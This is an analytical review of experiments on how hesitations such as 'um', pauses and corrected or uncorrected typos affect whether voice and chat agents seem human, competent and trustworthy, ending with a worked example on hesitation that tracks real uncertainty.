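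The underlying study, *Phonetic Reduction is Associated with Positive Assessment and other Pragmatic Functions* (Ward, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), examines human speech. An annotator marked reduced words in 31 minutes of English conversation and 25 minutes of Spanish. Speakers commonly reduced words when they said something favourable, such as "it was pretty cool", and an experiment with American English speakers confirmed that they reduced words more in a positive tone.

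UTEP describes this as a tendency to mumble "when we are in a good mood", which goes beyond the study. Ward and colleagues distinguish making a favourable remark from feeling happy, and note that earlier work found more reduction in sad speech. They also mention that reduced speech can make a person seem lazy or uninterested. So a bank's assistant programmed to mumble might sound bored to a worried customer. Researchers could test this by playing listeners the same synthetic sentence at several levels of precision, which the study of human conversations could not do.

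### Irritation and null results

A voice can become more humanlike but less likable. In *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice* (TechRadar, August 2026), Becca Caddy writes that ChatGPT's earlier voices were smooth and expressive but still "stunted and, well, robotic". She thinks the new voice is an attempt to remove the remaining robotic quality, and she dislikes it. Her complaints include "umms" and "hmms", drawn-out "yeeeahs" and pauses mid-thought.

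This is one journalist's reaction, and according to her headline, she also "accidentally discovered why it works". The voice also sighs, breathes and says "oooh", so the "um"s may not have been what annoyed her most. Still, if researchers had asked her only how humanlike the voice was, they could have recorded the update as an improvement. Listeners may also be less patient with a machine's "um" than with a friend's, because the friend needs the time and the machine could have answered at once.

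*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in humanlikeness between disfluent and fluent voice agents. *An investigation of human listeners' processing of disfluent robot speech* (Chen, 2024) found that fillers had no significant overall effect on how well people remembered what a machine told them. Participants heard short stories from a computer or from Furhat, a talking robot, in either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, then answered multiple-choice questions or retold the story.

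Chen found no benefit from fillers whether people listened with or without a robot, so the result does not mean that people ignore an "um" because a machine says it. It conflicts with Fraundorf and Watson's finding that fillers in human speech help listeners remember. It also weakens one practical argument for developers to add fillers to a machine's speech.

### Whether listeners hear a mind

The listeners in Japan chose which voice had more human touch, and those who heard the podcast voice chose which hesitation was more realistic. Neither group was asked whether the machine seemed to think or feel, so whether they attributed a mind to it can only be inferred from their answers. Researchers could measure this directly by asking about particular capacities, such as whether the voice seemed able to plan or to feel embarrassed, and comparing the answers for fluent and hesitant versions.

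In *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, nine- and ten-year-old children talked to a robot that was slow to reply and covered the delay with "um", "hmm" or "ah" and a gesture, such as a thoughtful pose. The fillers made the robot seem faster, more likeable, more human and more alive. They did not make it seem less intelligent or autonomous, but the thesis does not list either quality as improved. Seeming alive is closer to having a mind than sounding natural is, while intelligence and autonomy are closer to agency in particular. The robot may therefore have seemed more alive without seeming any better at thinking.

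The gestures could have produced much of this effect. The fillers were also compared with leaving a child to wait, and a robot that says "um" during a delay may seem more alive than one that appears to have stopped. The result gives little indication of what happens when a developer adds an "um" to an answer that is ready. In this experiment, an experimenter was secretly composing the robot's replies during the delays, and showed signs of less stress when the robot filled them.

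Chen and Yao (2026), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested what people infer when a robot hesitates. If a friend says "um, I'll tell you later if I could come to the party", many people will take it as a no. In the first experiment, 63 participants watched videos of a humanoid robot replying to a person's request or question, with or without hesitating. In a memory test afterwards, they were more likely to remember a reply as a rejection if the robot had hesitated. Another 59 people then heard the same conversations as exchanges between two humans and showed the same bias. Chen and Yao found no difference in the size of the bias between the two groups, but with only about 60 people in each, they could easily have missed a modest one.

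Participants therefore treated the robot's "um" as meaningful. They may have thought that the robot was reluctant, and so had a preference and perhaps some discomfort about expressing it. Or they may have recognised a familiar way of saying no, as a reader does when a character in a novel hesitates, without believing that the robot was really reluctant. The memory test recorded what they took the reply to mean, and both explanations predict the same answers. To tell which is right, the researchers would also have to ask participants whether the robot had wanted to refuse.

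## Whether typos make a chat agent seem human

Developers who want a chatbot to seem human can program it to make typos. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes him telling the BBC in 1952 that a machine taking his test could use tricks such as "waiting a bit before giving the answer, or making spelling mistakes". Programmers later added typos to chatbots they entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition.

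Experiments have produced opposite results on whether typos make a chat agent seem more human. In 2018 David Westerman, Aaron Cross and Peter Lindmark reported that typos made a chat partner seem less human. Their participants asked a fixed set of questions to a supposed chatbot operated by a researcher, and only some got answers with typos. But in *Imperfectly Human* (2024), Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch found that typos made a customer service agent seem more human if the agent then corrected them.

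### Live chats and screenshots

In Study 1A, Bluvstein and colleagues had 385 people chat with Angela, a scripted chatbot that picked out keywords in their answers. Participants were told only that Angela was a "research agent", not whether it was a person. For about half of them, Angela typed "helo" and corrected it to "*help", then later corrected "talking" to "*taking". On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated this version 3.99 for humanness on average, compared with 3.27 for the version without typos.

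In Study 1B, trained research assistants replaced the chatbot and typed the messages themselves. They scored 4.31 when they made and corrected typos and 3.58 when they made none. So without typos, real people scored below the middle of the scale and not far above the scripted bot. The comparison with the bot is rough, because the two experiments had different participants and the assistants also followed a script. Still, the result resembles the cases in which listeners took a fluent speaker for a machine.

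Corrected typos also helped in the other experiments, but by very different amounts. In the table, d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | What participants did | No typo | Corrected typo | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1A | Chatted with a scripted bot | 3.27 | 3.99 | 0.47 |
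| Study 1B | Chatted with a research assistant | 3.58 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Study 2 | Chatted with a scripted bot | 3.45 | 4.07 | 0.36 |
| Supplementary Study 2 | Answered a bot, mostly by choosing from set replies | 2.25 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| Study 1C | Read a screenshot of a greeting | 2.73 | 5.15 | 1.45 |
| Supplementary Study 1 | Read a screenshot of a greeting | 2.44 | 4.08 | 1.07 |
| Study 3, identity not stated | Watched a greeting appear | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.34 |
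| Study 3, known human | Watched a greeting appear | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Study 3, known chatbot | Watched a greeting appear | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.60 |

The effect was much larger when people only looked at a greeting than when they had a conversation. A greeting of a few lines contains almost no other evidence about who wrote it, so a typo stands out. In a conversation, people also see how the agent responds to what they say, and they rate it several minutes after seeing the typos. Customers have conversations, so the live experiments better indicate what a company could expect. Even these may slightly overstate the effect, because in Study 2 the researchers excluded 51 people whose questions had made the bot give an out-of-place reply, which revealed that it was a program.

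The screenshots are more useful for comparing one cue with another. A single corrected typo raised the humanness score far more than a photograph or a name did. In Supplementary Study 1, with 815 participants, replacing a cartoon avatar with a photograph of a real person raised the score only from 3.18 to 3.36, and giving the agent a name made no significant difference.

### What the humanness score measures

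Bluvstein and colleagues usually calculated humanness from four questions: how human the agent seemed, how likely it was to be a human or a bot, whether it would get a joke, and whether it ever got tired. The score therefore combines how humanlike the agent seemed, whether people thought it was a person, and whether they attributed a mind to it. The first question alone produced the same pattern. But it doesn't isolate humanlikeness either when people don't know what they are talking to, because anyone who has decided that Angela is a person will say that it seems human.

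In Supplementary Study 2, after chatting with the bot, 391 students said whether they thought it was a person from the customer service team or a chatbot. Among those who saw corrected typos, 20.3 per cent thought it was a person, compared with 4.7 per cent of those who saw no typos. The corrected typos evidently convinced some students, but most still recognised the chatbot.

Study 3 told some participants what the agent was. All 386 watched the same greeting, in which the agent, Angela, typed "esle" and corrected it to "else". Some had heard that Angela was a new AI-powered chatbot, some that Angela was a new employee, and the rest only that the company was developing a chat platform. When asked later, everyone in the chatbot group remembered that Angela was a chatbot. They still rated it as more human when it corrected a typo, though the effect was less than half as large as when its identity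 was uncertain. A company can therefore get some of the effect while disclosing that its agent is a chatbot.

Participants still rated the known chatbot with a corrected typo as less human (3.25) than the known employee without one (3.78). The chatbot's humanness score rose, but its warmth score hardly changed, with averages of 4.68 and 4.60. Participants may have thought it behaved more like a person without feeling any friendlier towards it.

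### Corrected and uncorrected typos

In Study 2, Bluvstein and colleagues tested whether the error or the correction mattered by adding a third version of the bot, which left typos such as "helo" uncorrected. The 518 participants gave it an average rating of 3.50, almost the same as the bot without typos (3.45) and well below the one that corrected them (4.07). The pattern was the same in Supplementary Study 2, with averages of 2.31 for uncorrected typos, 2.25 for no typos and 2.65 for corrected typos.

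One possible explanation is that people overlook a typo until someone corrects it. In Study 2, 38 per cent of those who saw uncorrected typos failed a question about what the agent had mistyped, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the corrections. But the researchers found the same pattern when they left out those who failed the question, so the correction seems to do more than draw attention to the error.

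The results for the identity question in Supplementary Study 2 are less clear. Ten per cent of the students who saw uncorrected typos thought the agent was a person, which is between the figures for students who saw corrected typos and those who saw no typos. The researchers found no significant difference between corrected and uncorrected typos, so an uncorrected typo may also persuade a few people that the agent is human.

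Bluvstein and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier ones to whether the errors were corrected. Researchers who found that errors made a bad impression had generally shown people finished text with the errors still in it. This explains why corrected typos might help when uncorrected ones hurt, though not why uncorrected typos made no difference in Study 2 but lowered ratings of humanness in Westerman, Cross and Lindmark's study. That discrepancy may depend on how many typos there are and how careless they look.

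### Why a correction might seem human

According to Bluvstein and colleagues, a sender who corrects a typo must have been checking her own message, which is evidence of a mind that monitors itself. The correction also suggests that she cares how she comes across, since most readers would have understood "helo" anyway. People tend to believe that machines lack this self-awareness and don't care what anyone thinks of them. Readers who believe this will take the correction as a sign that the sender is a person or, if they already know the agent is a machine, will find it more humanlike.

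The experiments support this argument's conclusion more than its premises. Participants rated how human the agent seemed, but the researchers did not report asking whether it seemed to be checking its messages or worrying about its image, so something else could explain the ratings.

Bluvstein and colleagues raise the possibility that corrected typos make a chat agent seem more human because hitting a neighbouring key suggests typing with fingers. On a standard keyboard, "o" is next to "p", so "helo" for "help" looks like a finger landing slightly off target. But uncorrected slips suggested fingers just as much, and they had no effect on the humanness score. In Supplementary Study 2, the bot wrote "meat" for "meet" and "plajiarisim" for "plagiarism". These are mainly spelling mistakes rather than finger slips, yet correcting them helped about as much as correcting the finger slips in Study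 2. The suggestion of fingers may contribute to the effect, but it can't fully explain it.

A correction may also show that someone is typing at that moment. If a company had written the greeting in advance, it would have fixed "esle" before any customer saw it. A reader could reason this way without any view about whether machines are self-aware. This would help explain why the typo had such a large effect even when people knew Angela was an employee. Service staff often paste in standard greetings, and the typo suggests that Angela wrote this one herself. This explanation works less well for the known chatbot, because nobody was operating it. In that case, people may have been responding to apparent self-monitoring, as the researchers propose, or just recognising a habit they associate with people.

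### The pratfall effect

Developers who add mistakes to a chatbot sometimes cite the pratfall effect, the finding that a blunder can make someone more likeable. In 1966 Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd had students listen to a recording of a contestant trying out for a quiz team. Spilling coffee on himself made the students like the contestant more if he had answered nearly every question correctly, but less if he had done poorly. In 1970 Robert Helmreich, Aronson and Jim LeFan found that people with average self-esteem liked the able contestant more after his blunder, while people with high or low self-esteem preferred him without it.

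The pratfall effect therefore requires the person to have shown unusual ability before the blunder. Angela made its first typo in its greeting, before it had shown any. The effect would be more likely if a chatbot made a typo just after solving a difficult problem. The pratfall effect also concerns liking, and in Study 1A corrected typos made Angela seem more human but not significantly warmer. *Is Making Mistakes Human?* (Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people liked a faulty robot more than a flawless one, but this does not show that they found it more human.

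### Predictions and side effects

Most people expect typos to put customers off. In a pilot survey of 403 people by Bluvstein and colleagues, interest in dealing with an agent averaged 3.80 out of 7 if the agent made and corrected typos and 5.76 if it made none. Only 18 per cent could think of a situation where they would prefer an agent that made typos.

People in Study 1C who saw a corrected typo reacted differently. They were more interested in dealing with the agent again (4.66 compared with 3.72) and expected it to be more helpful (5.12 compared with 4.02). But the survey described an agent who made several typos, while the screenshot showed one, so people may be right that repeated mistakes would annoy them.

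The benefit was also less clear in live chats. In Study 1A, participants rated Angela's helpfulness at 4.91 with typos and 4.70 without, but the difference was not significant. Bluvstein and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which typos raised humanness ratings and participants who rated Angela as more human also rated her as more helpful. This is weak evidence that seeming human makes an agent seem helpful, because someone who enjoyed the chat might rate the agent highly on both.

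Corrected typos had inconsistent effects on people's willingness to give personal information. After chatting with the research assistants in Study 1B, people said they would share an average of 6.60 out of 18 personal details with an agent who had corrected typos, and 4.44 with one who had made none. But in Study 1A the figures were 1.63 and 1.82 out of six, and in Study 2 people answered about the same number of personal questions in either case. The researchers suggest that two impressions work against each other. In Study 3, the corrected typo made the agent seem more human but also more careless (3.84 compared with 2.21 for carelessness). Customers might be more willing to confide in an agent that seems human, but not if it also seems likely to mishandle their details.

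### Typing errors that nobody corrects

Bührke and colleagues had 228 people, with an average age of about 25, each book an electric bicycle through one of four German-language chatbots. Two of the chatbots were plain, and two had humanlike features, including a name, emoticons and a delay before each reply. One chatbot of each type made typing errors and left them uncorrected. The errors were modelled on a classification of human typing mistakes and appeared repeatedly, including in the greeting, the question about the date and the list of cities. The participants knew they were using a chatbot, and the humanlike version introduced itself as Laura and said that it was not human.

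| Average score | Plain, no errors | Plain, errors | Humanlike, no errors | Humanlike, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 4.33 | 3.85 | 6.50 | 5.76 |
| Social presence | 1.63 | 1.80 | 3.76 | 3.13 |
| Service quality | 4.25 | 4.04 | 5.41 | 5.02 |

These are weighted combinations of several ratings and can't be compared directly with the scores in *Imperfectly Human*. Typing errors lowered perceived humanness overall. For the humanlike bot, they undid about a third of the advantage that its name, emoticons and other features gave it. The smaller drop for the plain bot was not significant when the researchers tested it separately, and neither was the effect on service quality.

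However, the humanness score combined ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was with ratings of how competent, conscientious and committed it was. A person who makes repeated typing errors may seem less competent and conscientious but no less human, so part of the drop could reflect lower trust in the chatbot's competence. But this can't explain why typing errors in the humanlike bot also reduced social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, which Bührke and colleagues measured with questions about human contact, warmth and sociability.

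In their comments, some participants blamed the developer. One wrote that "typing errors are a sign of unprofessionalism", and another wanted the developer to correct the mistakes before releasing the bot. They apparently thought a person had made the errors while writing the bot's script. That explanation is harder to apply to "helo" followed by "*help", because an overlooked error wouldn't come with a correction. Their reaction may also depend on how the bot otherwise behaves. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that minor errors seem more normal in a chatbot that seems humanlike.

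### Hesitating and editing on screen

Most chat programs show only finished messages. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three chat agents that let the user watch each message being typed. All three used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The Blue agent typed quickly and made no changes. Green slowed down and paused as if thinking. Red also paused, and it went back to delete, insert or replace words, with a cursor showing where. The program chose these edits at random, sometimes typing a synonym and then replacing it with the word GPT-3.5 had produced.

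Participants discussed hobbies with each agent for up to five messages, without knowing whether their partner was a person. Red averaged 2.91 out of 5 for human-likeness, Blue 2.46 and Green 1.73. Six participants preferred Red, three Blue and two Green.

However, only 11 of the 20 people recruited provided usable data, and the differences were not statistically significant. Zhou and Hu still count Red's lead over Blue as support for their prediction that self-editing makes an agent more human-like. Red paused as well as editing, so comparing it with Green, which only paused, is the fairer test of editing. The gap between Red and Green is larger, but the content of the conversations could explain some of it. Several people complained that Green repeated itself or lost track of the topic, even though all three agents used the same model.

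The comments suggest that a visible correction must look like a change someone would want to make and must not seem like an act. Zhou and Hu acknowledge that their random substitutions could seem irrelevant to the sentence, and one participant found the corrections at the ends of sentences unusual. Another noticed Red correcting its typos, thought it was trying to mimic a human, and found this "creepy". Pauses alone did worst in this small group, possibly because a slow reply is annoying when the wait appears to produce nothing.

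### A typo as proof of a human writer

Many of these reactions depend on what people think machines do, and those beliefs have changed since most of the experiments. Bluvstein and colleagues used live chatbots that followed scripts, and told participants in Study 1A that they were helping with research on well-being during COVID-19. Readers in the experiments reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) still expected machines to write badly. They were 5 per cent more likely to attribute a self-presentation to AI if it had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15 per cent less likely to come from AI.

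By 2025 many people had come to associate small errors with human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), experienced users mentioned grammar and punctuation in about a quarter of their explanations for judging a text to be human or AI, treating perfect grammar as a sign of AI and minor errors as a sign of a person. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who agreed that AI writes grammatically correct text tended to identify AI text better than those who disagreed, at least among participants who received no feedback. In *Our Heuristics to Spot AI-Generated Content are Useless*, scientistmom1 summarizes a 2026 study in which university professors listed the absence of language errors among their top signs that AI wrote a student's essay.

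Attitudes to typos in personal writing also seem to be changing. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research that people saw typos as a bad sign, especially in online dating (Hindi (2026), *Does a typo prove you’re human?*). In May 2026 she suggested that a typo may now show that the writer cares, "because you took the time to write it yourself" (Hindi (2026), *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*). Some people have begun adding typos on purpose to prove that they are not using AI (Vermes, *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI*).

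These uncorrected typos are the kind that had no effect on humanness in Study 2 and lowered it for the bicycle chatbots. The results might be different today. The bicycle customers could blame a typo on the developer who wrote the script, but nobody writes a language model's replies line by line, and the model seldom misspells a common word by accident. Someone who knows this might take even an uncorrected "helo" as a sign of a person. But the reports from 2025 and 2026 only describe what people believe and say about typos. Repeating Study 2 with a current language model would show how people react to the same chat agent with and without typos.

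In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in shared rooms, and the people made about twice as many spelling errors. A cue that is twice as common in people raises the chance that a writer is human from 50 to 67 per cent, which is useful but far from proof. One of the models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, made errors almost as often as people did, so a typo would have been nearly worthless for detecting it.

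A machine can also seem casual without misspelling anything. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier report of their experiment, includes the persona prompt that worked so well for GPT-4.5. Its style instructions are never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes and usually to write fewer than five words. They don't include making typos, though an interrogator who saw "dont" might have counted it as one.

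Fast Company Middle East's *This ‘anti-Grammarly’ AI tool adds typos to your emails on purpose* describes a tool that deliberately adds typos to AI-assisted emails so that they look imperfectly human. If many people use such tools, typos will lose their value as evidence of a human, just as "um"s do.

A typo may also make little difference to readers who don't suspect that AI wrote a message, since they are unlikely to be looking for typos. Zhu and Molnar, whose experiment appears in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, showed people personal messages such as an apology. Participants who were told nothing about who wrote a message judged the sender as favourably as those who were told that a person wrote it. Bluvstein and colleagues, by contrast, asked their participants outright how human the agent seemed, and many were already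 unsure whether Angela was a bot.

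## Whether hesitation raises or lowers trust in what is said

Unlike most typos, a hesitation before an answer can give people reason to doubt what is said, because speakers hesitate more when they are unsure. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which speakers said "uh" and "um" when they were not certain of their answers. If listeners treat a machine's "um" the same way, adding it for warmth may make the machine somewhat less credible. Several experiments with synthetic voices suggest that it does, but one found something closer to the opposite.

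### What listeners conclude from a pause

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, had people answer general knowledge questions aloud and say how strongly they felt they knew each answer. Listeners then judged whether the speaker knew the answer, and gave lower ratings when it came slowly or with rising intonation. A further experiment used recordings edited to control the pauses. Answers that came after five seconds got lower ratings than answers that came after one. Answers with a filled pause ("um" or "uh") got lower ratings than answers with a silent one, and it did not seem to matter which filler the speaker used.

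When the speaker failed to answer, the pattern reversed. Listeners rated speakers who said "um... I don't know" as more likely to know the answer than those who said "I don't know" at once. The hesitation may mean that the speaker almost remembers the answer, while an immediate "I don't know" probably means she has no idea. A customer who hears "um, I can't find that reservation" from a booking line may think the reservation is in the system and ask again, even though the search found nothing.

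Gesturing does not seem to cancel the effect. Can Avcı and colleagues tested this in two studies in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (2025), which Dolan describes in detail in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (2025). In the first, 42 Turkish speakers watched videos of people giving directions and rated how well each speaker knew the way. In the second, 43 others watched an actress give directions fluently or disfluently, while keeping her hands still, drawing shapes in the air or moving her hands in time with her speech. Both groups rated disfluent speakers as less knowledgeable, and the gestures made no significant difference. Despite Dolan's title, these were not gestures of confidence, so a firm nod or a steady gaze might still help a disfluent speaker seem knowledgeable.

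Some speakers in the first study also corrected themselves, for example from "left" to "right". A listener who doubts such directions is reacting to a mistake as well as to the interruption. An "um" on its own is weaker evidence that the directions are wrong, since the speaker may know the way and be trying to remember a street name.

### Synthetic voices that hesitate

Listeners hear doubt in a synthetic "uh" too. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) used a voice trained on one Irishman's unscripted speech. It spoke eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", with an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all, at three pitches and three speeds. Thirty-five people rated each recording on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident". Fast, low-pitched speech sounded more confident, but the "uh" had the largest effect, making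 the voice sound more hesitant, especially when it came in the middle of the sentence.

Every sentence began with "I think", so the hedge cannot explain the difference between the versions. The scale is more of a problem, because listeners rated how hesitant each recording sounded. An "uh" is a hesitation, so they would naturally rate a recording with one as more hesitant, whether or not they believed it less.

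In *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023), 20 listeners also rated competence. They heard 30- to 40-second clips in which a synthetic voice lectured on science or taught outdoor skills, repeating either four or eight words. In half the clips, the voice put an "um" between the repeated words, as in "we'll um we'll discuss". The "um"s did not significantly change ratings of general competence. But they made the speaker sound less confident and made listeners less willing to rely on it to teach them something new, a measure closer to competence trust.

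The repetitions did more damage than the "um"s, and unusual repetitions did the most. People often repeat "the" while they work out the rest of a phrase, but seldom repeat "by" or "between". A voice that repeated words like "by" seemed less competent than one that repeated words like "the" just as often. Inserting stumbles at random, as the makers of the simulated pastor did, is therefore a problem, because the program will often choose words that people rarely stumble on.

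A second experiment tested whether an excuse would help. Thirty-two new listeners heard lectures without "um"s, and for half of them the voice also apologised for being nervous. The table gives the average ratings of general competence, from 1 to 7.

| Version of the lecture | No apology | Apology for nerves |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight repetitions, all of common kinds | 4.13 | 4.63 |
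| Eight repetitions, half of them unusual | 3.38 | 4.81 |

Every difference between versions was significant without the apology, but none was with it. Kirkland and colleagues call this discounting, meaning that listeners who have another explanation for a stumble stop treating it as a sign of incompetence. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the drop from 5.69 to 3.38 is large.

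The excuse was also untrue, since a speech synthesiser does not get nervous. According to the researchers, listeners accepted it even though they knew the speaker was not a real person. A developer could instead have the assistant give the real reason for a delay, such as a slow connection. That would be fair to the caller as long as the reason had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

Sounding sure may matter more for a machine than for a person. Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, had 40 Chinese listeners rate statements spoken in a confident or doubtful tone by people and by AI copies of their voices. The confident tone improved ratings of both, but more so for the AI voices, particularly on social impressions. The experiment varied tone of voice, not disfluency, so it only suggests that an "um" might also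 lower ratings of a machine more than ratings of a person.

### The naming game

*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* seems to contradict all this. Jacka and colleagues report that people found a disfluent agent more competent and dependable than a fluent one. The paper reports 61 participants, all native English speakers from Ireland, but the analysis covers only 56, with 30 in the fluent group and 26 in the disfluent group.

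Each participant watched a "Finding partner..." screen for half a minute, then played an online game with what appeared to be a live partner but was a set of synthetic recordings. For one group, the recordings began with "uh" or "um". The two players took turns naming objects on a five-by-five grid for the other to select. Some squares were visible only to the participant and others only to the partner. Participants never found out whether they had selected the right object.

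Participants rated their partner's competence and dependability in a questionnaire before and after the game. The two groups started with similar ratings. Afterwards, ratings of the fluent agent had fallen sharply, while those of the disfluent agent had hardly changed. The "um"s therefore seem to have kept ratings from falling rather than raised them.

Participants filled in the first questionnaire before they heard the agent, so their answers reflected what they expected of speech agents in general. The fluent agent fell short of those expectations and the disfluent one met them. Any explanation of the result therefore has to include why the fluent voice disappointed participants.

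Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited the game. Neither player could see everything, so a partner who paused before describing an object may have seemed to be taking the situation into account. A fluent voice may have sounded like the recording it was, which would have said the same thing whatever was on the grid. This explanation might lead one to expect that people would also find the disfluent agent more humanlike. Jacka and colleagues found no significant difference in humanlikeness, but an agent can seem more attentive without seeming more human.

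The players' behaviour does not show whether hesitation raised or lowered trust. When a grid contained a large ring and a small one, a player could say "the small ring" instead of "the ring". Players may have added "small" more often for the disfluent agent when the agent could not see the larger ring, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. People might give a partner extra detail because they think it can handle the detail, or because they think it is struggling.

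The difference in competence ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, as it easily passed the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing three scales. But the study used one voice, one short game and no more than 30 people in each group, so it is hard to know how far the result would carry over to other settings. The game also differed from the lectures in ways that would favour the hesitant speaker. The agent hesitated only at the start of a turn, where Kirkland and colleagues found that an "uh" did less harm. It also never had to be right about anything the player couldn't see, whereas a lecturer is supposed to know the material already.

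Other results on fillers are also mixed. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites one study in which voice agents seemed less intelligent when they used conversational fillers, and another in which fillers that fitted the context made an agent seem more competent during a delay. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a related finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. That finding concerns stated uncertainty rather than "um"s, but it fits the idea that people sometimes interpret hesitation as a sign of care.

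### Errors that seem normal

In the naming game the agent made no obvious mistakes. When a system does make one, seeming human can protect its reputation. Brendel and colleagues argue that users normally look for the cause of an error, which makes them less satisfied. A minor error by a humanlike agent seems normal, since everyone makes mistakes, so users are less likely to ask what caused it. Two experiments generally supported this account.

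Suppose a hotel's chat agent confirms a booking for the 13th when the guest asked for the 30th, and the guest corrects it. If the agent seems mechanical, he may suspect that it misreads numbers and check the price and the number of nights too. If it seems like a friendly receptionist, he may blame the mistake on a moment's inattention and check nothing else. He is happier with the service in the second case, but he has learned less about when the agent fails, and he trusts it too much if it does misread numbers.

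Brendel and colleagues measured satisfaction, so the effect on trust is an inference from their theory. Still, a person who does not look for the cause of an error is less likely to find it. They advise companies to use humanlike design particularly for agents that are more likely to make errors, such as those that use large language models, and less for reliable agents that follow a script. This makes the problem more worrying, because users would be least inclined to investigate errors in the systems that make the most.

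Hesitations could contribute to this effect if they make an agent seem humanlike, but the evidence that they do is mixed. If they do, an "um" might both lower trust in the answer that follows it and make the user more forgiving when an answer turns out to be wrong.

### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments asked people for ratings, which may not match what people do. Someone may rate a voice as trustworthy and still check what it tells her, or rate it as untrustworthy and follow its advice because checking is a nuisance. Ratings are not always consistent with one another either. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans asked a simulated language model set questions about health, travel and other subjects. Some only read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated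 the same answers as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

A more humanlike voice does not reliably raise stated trust either. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a smart speaker or a robot with one of four voices, which differed in how human they sounded. The voice affected how humanlike the agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust, whether people rated the agent as they would a person (for competence and honesty) or a device (for reliability and usefulness).

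To measure reliance, researchers need to give people a decision with something at stake. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, put participants in charge of a road maintenance company. On each of 12 evenings, they got a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the road. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and leaving the road unsalted cost $3,000 if it froze. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost when the chance of freezing was above one in three. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

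The forecasts came as speech, text or a graph, and each format had a plain and a vaguer version. In the vaguer spoken version, a synthetic voice used words such as "might" and "could potentially", paused for a fifth of a second before each temperature, and said the numbers and hedges more slowly and at a lower pitch. The experiment's 109 participants trusted the spoken forecasts most, rating them 6 to 14 per cent higher than the graphs. But they also took more risks with the spoken forecasts, leaving roads unsalted when the chance of ice was above one in three. Making a forecast vaguer had no detectable effect on decisions or trust.

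A follow-up experiment in *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), with 218 participants, used six voices instead of one, all pausing and slowing down in the same way, and added an unlabelled graph. Spoken forecasts again led listeners to make riskier decisions, leaving icy roads unsalted, but this time people did not trust the spoken forecasts more. A company that relied on the trust ratings would have concluded that speech had an advantage after the first experiment and made no difference after the second, and would have missed the riskier decisions in both.

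These experiments come closest to testing whether people act on a machine's hesitation, but the test is weak. The hesitation lasted only a fifth of a second, compared with the pauses of one and five seconds that Brennan and Williams used, and the voice never said "um". All the forecasts were also about equally uncertain, so the hesitation could not have helped anyone tell a reliable forecast from an unreliable one.

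### An "um" that tracks real uncertainty

Hesitation would be useful if it came only before answers that were more likely to be wrong. Suppose a rail company's voice assistant answers 1,000 questions about connections. It says "um" before 200 answers, and gets 60 per cent of them right. It gives the other 800 fluently, and gets 95 per cent right, which makes its overall accuracy 88 per cent. A second assistant has the same overall accuracy but says "um" before 200 answers chosen at random, so its hesitant answers are as accurate as its fluent ones.

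If a wrong answer delays a traveller by 30 minutes, and a 5-minute check catches any mistake, checking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above one in six.

| | "Um" tracks accuracy | "Um" is random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after "um" | 80 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Wrong answers given fluently | 40 of 800 | 96 of 800 |
| Minutes lost if nobody checks | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Minutes lost if everyone checks after "um" | 2,200 | 3,880 |

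With the first assistant, travellers who check after an "um" catch two-thirds of the mistakes and save a lot of time. With the second, they spend just as long checking but catch only a fifth of the mistakes. This saves less time than the checking takes, so they would do better to ignore the "um"s. They would need many calls to find out which assistant they have.

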